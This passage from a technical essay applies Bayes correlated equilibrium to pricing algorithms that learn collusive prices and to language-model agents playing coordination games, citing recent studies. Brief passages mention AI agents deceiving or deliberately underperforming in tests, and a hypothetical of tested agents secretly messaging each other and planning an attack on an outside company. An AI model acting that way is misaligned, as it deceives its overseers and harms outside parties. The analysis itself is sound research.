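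Their further tests make deterrence a less convincing explanation. The rival usually responded in the same way to a forced price increase. When they matched the programs with an opponent that would keep its price high until somebody undercut it, 77 per cent undercut it within four periods and lost its cooperation for good. They also calculated each program's most profitable plan against its partner, holding the partner's table fixed. Switching to that plan would have raised discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average, and in all but one pair at least one program could have gained. So these high prices are generally not an equilibrium of the repeated game either. The prices seem to last because the programs stop experimenting before they find the profitable deviations. In five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, the average gain was still 10.4 per cent.

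Newer algorithms may learn to punish more effectively. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) uses soft actor-critic, a method in which neural networks choose from a continuous range of prices. After 50,000 periods, compared with about a million for Q-learning, profits were on average 30 per cent of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of the tests. But it was unprofitable in 41 per cent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level, so an unprofitable cut is not in itself a sign of collusion. Frick did not calculate the best longer deviation, the calculation that changed the conclusion for Q-learning.

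*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that programs can also reach high prices by estimating demand with the wrong model and then choosing the best price under that model. The same article cites a proof that some algorithms that rely on average past payoffs, including exponential weights, converge to the Nash equilibrium in repeated price competition. Whether programs end up inside the static set therefore depends on the algorithm, even in the same market.

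Field data cannot easily separate these explanations. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Learned punishments could explain this, but so could several kinds of learning error. Researchers now also look for punishments in language models' pricing, as in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026).

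### What a bound for the repeated game would need

In a repeated game, a player chooses a plan for responding to every history, so obedience would have to apply to whole plans. A firm must be willing to follow its plan after a price cut, including any punishment the plan requires. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* extends BCE to games with several stages, but the analyst still has to specify how much the firms care about the future and what they can observe about past prices.

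These assumptions matter a great deal. In Calvano and colleagues' market, each firm earns 0.338 per period at the monopoly price and 0.223 at the Nash price. A firm that undercuts the monopoly price for one period can earn at most 0.412 in that period. If both firms charge the Nash price forever after any cut, cutting is unprofitable as long as a firm values next period's profit at 39 per cent or more of today's. The Q-learning simulations use 95 per cent. At that level, the monopoly price and every common price between it and the Nash price are equilibrium outcomes. A bound that allowed for all plans that punish price cuts would therefore restrict prices very little.

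It might be narrower if the analyst knew that the firms were impatient, saw each other's prices only with a delay or used programs with very short memories. But it would have to allow for mistakes, since most of the Q-learning programs were not playing their best response. An analyst who knows the firms' costs and demand can at least check whether the static bound applies by calculating regret from the record of prices. Here regret would be about 0.03 per period, or a tenth of profit, and would not shrink over time.

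## Language-model agents: which assumptions hold and what can be claimed

The pricing programs in the last section kept tables of estimated profits, so researchers could calculate how far each program was from its best response. A language-model agent is harder to inspect. It receives a description of its situation, writes a choice, and may run code or exchange messages with other agents. If two companies use such agents to negotiate, an outsider may know what each company wants but not what either agent expects the other to do.

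An outsider can apply Bayes correlated equilibrium without knowing what information the agents have. But the concept assumes that he knows the payoffs, that the agents share a prior, that each chooses the best action given its beliefs, and that they play only once. Any of these assumptions can fail with language-model agents.

### When an agent's payoffs differ from its instructions

In an experiment, the payoffs are usually numbers in the agent's instructions. They are its payoffs in the game-theoretic sense only if its choices tend to maximise them. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) treats an AI agent's objective, capabilities, beliefs and information as private, so whoever deploys the agent may be unsure of all four. The model assumes this, and Tian motivates the assumption with research on deception and on agents that deliberately underperform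 in tests.

Tian also describes a 2026 model by Bergemann, Koh and Morris in which a more capable agent can imitate a less capable one, but not always the reverse. If real agents imitate less capable ones, an analyst who tests an agent to learn what actions it can take may miss some of them.

How much the analyst can predict depends on what he knows about the payoffs. Suppose Carol and Dan each send an agent to play their coordination game, with M = 1, L = 2 and p = 0.4 as before. The probability that exactly one agent plays B is then at most 4/15, or about 0.27. If the analyst knows only that L is between 1.5 and 4, he has to use the lowest value, 1.5, and the bound rises to 0.8/2.5 = 0.32.

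Different motives can have a larger effect. Suppose that each agent counts its partner's payoff as much as its own, as a developer might want from a helpful assistant. Let x and y again be the probabilities that exactly one agent plays B in state b and in state a. Adding the two agents' obedience conditions for B and simplifying, then doing the same for A, gives

4b(BB) + 2a(BB) ≥ x + 2y,

4a(AA) + 2b(AA) ≥ 2x + y.

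The two left sides add up to at most 4(1 − x − y), and the two right sides add up to 3(x + y). So x + y can be as high as 4/7, about 0.57, which is more than twice the original bound. An agent that might leave its partner alone with B is now more willing to risk being alone with B.

An analyst may not be able to tell from data on play which payoffs are correct, since several sets of payoffs can fit the same behaviour, as they did for the forecasters. An analyst who has a list of plausible sets can calculate the bound for each and report the largest.

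### Agents from different developers

Two copies of one model with the same instructions plausibly start with the same prior, but agents from different developers may not. An agent's beliefs may be some complicated property of its neural network. Many priors about another agent's private information are reasonable, and observation often does little to correct them. Separate training processes are therefore unlikely to produce the same prior unless the developers arrange it.

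Without a common prior, the 4/15 bound disappears, and the two agents in every pair may be sure of different things. Such disagreement can also hurt the agents. Suppose one agent threatens to do damage worth 10 to another unless it hands over 3. Some agents that make such threats are committed to carrying them out, and others are bluffing. The target gives in only if it puts the probability of commitment above 0.3, and a committed agent makes the threat only if it expects the target to give in. If both agents use the same probability and know this, they agree on whether it is above 0.3, so nobody carries out a threat. But suppose the threatening agent puts it at 0.5 and assumes that the target does too, when the target puts it at 0.2. A committed agent then makes the threat, the target refuses, and the agent carries it out, which is the worst outcome for both.

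Developers could prevent this by agreeing on a rule that turns evidence both agents have seen into a single probability. Averaging the agents' reported probabilities would work less well, because a target would gain by understating how seriously it takes threats. Without such a rule, the analyst needs another reason to assume a common prior, such as a long record of play under stable conditions.

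Obedience may not hold when a model plays a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect in every BCE. But an agent that knows it is facing its own copy might reason that the copy will choose whatever it chooses, and cooperate. Obedience excludes this reasoning because it compares a player's actions while holding the other players' behaviour fixed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and shows that they can treat their own choice as evidence about a similar agent's choice. These agents are mathematical ideals, so the theory does not establish that present models reason this way, but it gives an analyst a reason to check before assuming that two copies will defect.

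### How well do language models obey in one-shot games?

An agent may also fail to choose the best action given its own beliefs. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, cites two 2026 studies on this. Yamin and colleagues found that language models often make decisions that are inconsistent with the probabilities they state. Ge and colleagues found that models departed substantially from maximising expected payoffs when choosing between risky options, and that noisy sampling described their behaviour better.

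Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) collected 201,600 decisions from six OpenAI models for *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*. The introduction describes them as GPT-5.x models, but the appendix lists full-size and mini versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. All are older than the leading models of autumn 2026. The six models played twelve two-player, two-action games that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura had earlier studied with people. Each prompt included the payoff table, a statement that both players were choosing at the same time, and a request for a single letter. It did not include past rounds, a shared signal or any information about who the opponent was.

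These games are useful for testing obedience. Their best responses cycle, as in matching pennies, so both players must randomise in equilibrium and each game has only one correlated equilibrium. Because the payoffs are also certain, BCE gives a single exact prediction for each game, whatever the players know. Hidden information therefore cannot explain any systematic difference between play and that prediction.

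Zhao and colleagues measure the distance between a prediction and observed play with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match. For human players, the equilibrium prediction has an average distance of 0.085. Zhao and colleagues reduce this by adding slack to each obedience condition:

Σ ρ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ γᵢ(aᵢ).

Here ρ is the distribution of play, the sum runs over the other players' actions, and the slack γᵢ(aᵢ) is the most that player i may forgo, on average over all plays, by choosing aᵢ instead of a′. Many distributions can satisfy the relaxed conditions. The correlated quantal response equilibrium is the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one closest to making every combination of actions equally likely. With no slack it is a correlated equilibrium, and with enough slack it makes all combinations equally likely. Zhao and colleagues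 choose the slack that brings the prediction closest to the observed frequencies.

They compare it with logit quantal response equilibrium, an older model in which players randomise independently and choose better actions more often. The table gives average distances from observed play:

| Players | Sets of frequencies | Correlated quantal response | Logit quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 12 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
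| Two AI models | 432 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| A person and an AI model (constructed) | 144 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

Zhao and colleagues produced the last row by multiplying the frequencies of people's choices by those of the AI models' choices. No person played against an AI model. Multiplying the frequencies makes the two players' actions independent by construction, which suits the older model. The row therefore cannot show how people behave when they know they are facing an AI agent.

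The advantage in the second row is small and probably not due to correlation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their model gains from describing joint behaviour as well as from having separate slack for each action. But the AI models had no shared signal, so any correlation between their choices must be due to chance. Their model also has four slack values to fit four frequencies that sum to one, while the older model has one adjustable number. Zhao and colleagues fitted and scored both models on the same data, so the comparison does not show which would predict new play better.

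Even with this freedom, the new model fits AI play much less well than human play, but this does not necessarily mean that the AI models obeyed less well. In a separate game with three actions, pairs made up of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini played the only pure Nash equilibrium 98 or 99 per cent of the time, so they were obeying almost perfectly. The new model still fitted their play poorly because the entropy rule spreads probability over several outcomes. The comparison with human play is also uneven, because the people played 200 rounds and had time to learn.

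An analyst who wants robust predictions can keep the slack and drop the entropy rule, because robust predictions cover every outcome the conditions allow, and the rule selects only one. He can estimate the slack from a record of play by calculating the agent's swap regret for each action.

### A bound for agents that obey imperfectly

Zhao and colleagues define slack for games with certain payoffs, but the same step works for a BCE. Suppose that each agent in Carol and Dan's game may forgo up to 0.05, on average over all plays, by obeying recommendations to play B. The conditions for B become

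b(BB) + 0.05 ≥ 2b(BA) + 3a(BA),

b(BB) + 0.05 ≥ 2b(AB) + 3a(AB).

Adding them gives 2b(BB) + 0.1 ≥ 2x + 3y. Since b(BB) is at most 0.4 − x, this implies 0.9 ≥ 4x + 3y, so the upper bound on x + y rises from 4/15 to 0.30. In general, a slack of ε raises the bound by 2ε/(L + M).

The private alarms from the email game can produce this outcome if each sounds alone with probability 1/4 instead of 2/9 in state a. An agent that hears an alarm then gives state b a probability of 8/11. It expects about 0.18 from playing B and 0.27 from playing A, so it loses 0.09 by obeying the alarm and playing B. It hears an alarm in 55 per cent of plays, so its average loss is 0.05 per play.

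Both halves of the equivalence proof still work if the agents tolerate average losses of this size, so the bound of 0.30, like the original bound, holds for every information structure.

The analyst must say how the slack is defined and on what payoff scale. If an agent tolerates a loss of 0.05 each time it plays B, rather than on average over all plays, the bound is about 0.295. Zhao and colleagues divide all payoffs by the largest change that one player's switch can cause, which is 3 in this game, so our 0.05 would be about 0.017 on their scale.

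Conversely, if exactly one agent played B in 40 per cent of plays, 4x + 3y would be at least 1.2. If the payoffs and the common prior were right, the two agents would have to forgo an average of at least 0.2 each. An analyst who thinks this is too much to blame on careless choices should look for a mistake in the other assumptions.

### Agents that play repeatedly

The models in Zhao and colleagues' experiment had no past or future interactions to consider, but deployed agents usually do. Kang asks when reasoning agents that meet repeatedly will approach a Nash equilibrium. In Kang's model, an agent has a list of strategies its opponent might be using and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities and plays the best response to it.

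This is usually not the best response to the agent's beliefs as a whole. But if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. If the agent gives one strategy a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, it loses at most 0.18. At 0.99 and 0.01, the most it can lose is 0.02. So the agent's choices improve as it learns, even though it still draws at random.

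Kang proves that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining repeated game. The proof assumes that the agents see all past actions and that each agent's list is finite and includes the strategy its opponent is following. It also assumes that play eventually rules out the strategies on the list that would call for a different response. The result does not cover a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors. In an extension, the agents must learn their payoffs from noisy private results.

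Kang tested this with copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, in five repeated games, and reports that the results agreed with the theory. But the model did only part of the reasoning. It picked its opponent's strategy from a short list, and a program then simulated the possible replies and chose the best one. Kang designed the lists so that the conditions would hold. If the agents came from two companies, nobody could easily check that each had the other's real strategy on its list.

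Even if the theorem applies, the one-shot BCE bound may not hold, because an equilibrium of a repeated game can include actions that no BCE of the one-shot game allows. The one-shot bound is safer for agents that only predict the next move and respond to it. Kang shows that, under similar conditions, such agents eventually play an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

### Mistakes that experience does not correct

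Many agents cannot see everything the others have done. Meulemans and colleagues describe a 1995 result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer for this case. If each agent plans optimally given its beliefs, updates them by Bayes' rule and initially gives some weight to the truth, the agents approach a subjective correlated equilibrium. Each agent's private history serves as the mediator's message. Given that history, the agent's plan is optimal according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what it will observe if it follows the plan. They may be wrong about what would happen if it did something else.

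Suppose that Carol's agent always plays B and Dan's always plays A. Neither has seen the payoff table, and each observes only its own payoff. Carol's agent loses 2 every time but is convinced that playing A would lose it 10. Dan's agent gets 0 and is convinced that playing B would lose it 2. Each agent correctly predicts the payoff from the action it plays and never tries the other, so it never discovers its mistake. As a result, exactly one of the two agents plays B every time, while the bound allows this at most 4/15 of the time.

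The bound fails because the obedience condition uses the true payoffs, while these agents act on false beliefs about them. Ordinary BCE can therefore exclude a subjective correlated equilibrium. This would not happen if the agents knew the payoffs and saw all past actions. Kalai and Lehrer showed that play in every subjective equilibrium would then match play in some Nash equilibrium.

An analyst who knows the payoffs can find such a mistake in the record of play. Carol's agent would have earned 0.6 on average from A, so its regret is 2.6 per play. An analyst who does not know the payoffs may have to make the agents try other actions. Kalai and Lehrer's result applies to agents that treat their own choices as separate from the world they predict, and Meulemans and colleagues derive a different version for agents that also predict themselves.

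### Agents that are not isolated

Analysts can also be wrong about which agents are in contact. Suppose a developer tests many agents on the same task and believes they are isolated, but the agents have found a way to exchange messages. Some use it to plan an attack on an outside company's computers.

An analyst who assumed the agents were isolated would have the wrong information structure. BCE would cover the messages, because it allows players to have any extra information and to coordinate in any way. A bound on how the agents do the intended task would therefore be valid whether or not they were isolated, provided the other assumptions held. But the analyst would not predict the attack if they had left attacks on outside companies off the list of actions or misunderstood the agents' goals.

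### What an analyst can report

An analyst should first state the players, actions, payoffs, payoff states and prior, and say how he knows each. For language-model agents, he should also record the model version, the instructions and the tools, because Kang cites experiments in which small changes in wording changed behaviour markedly. He should then state what he is sure the agents know, and leave open anything he is unsure of, including whether they can send each other messages.

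Next, he can use linear programming to calculate the largest and smallest values of whatever he wants to predict. He should repeat the calculation with each doubtful assumption relaxed. For Carol and Dan's agents, the results are as follows:

| Assumptions | Highest probability that exactly one agent plays B |
|---|---|
| Payoffs as stated, common prior, exact obedience | 0.27 |
| Each agent may forgo 0.05 on average by playing B | 0.30 |
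| L may be as low as 1.5 | 0.32 |
| L may be as low as 1.5 and each agent may forgo 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Each agent values its partner's payoff as much as its own | 0.57 |
| The agents may have different priors | 1 |
| The agents may have false beliefs about payoffs from actions they never try | 1 |

If the agents come from different developers and have no shared history, the analyst should report the bound of 1, which means he can predict nothing about this quantity.

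An analyst with data should allow for chance before saying that play has broken a bound. With 200 independent plays, the number in each of Zhao and colleagues' sets of AI frequencies, the 0.27 bound is convincingly broken only if exactly one agent plays B in more than about 32 per cent of plays. With 2,000 plays, the threshold falls to about 28 per cent. Breaking the bound means that at least one assumption is wrong, but doesn't identify which one. The analyst can then calculate how much slack would explain the result, check the record for messages between the agents, or make them try actions they have been avoiding.

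If the frequency is only 20 per cent, he can say that the data do not contradict the bound. He should not claim that the agents share a prior, that they have not been communicating or that they have the goals stated in their instructions, because agents that meet none of these conditions could produce the same frequency. He also should not assume that the result still holds after a developer updates one of the models or gives it a new tool.
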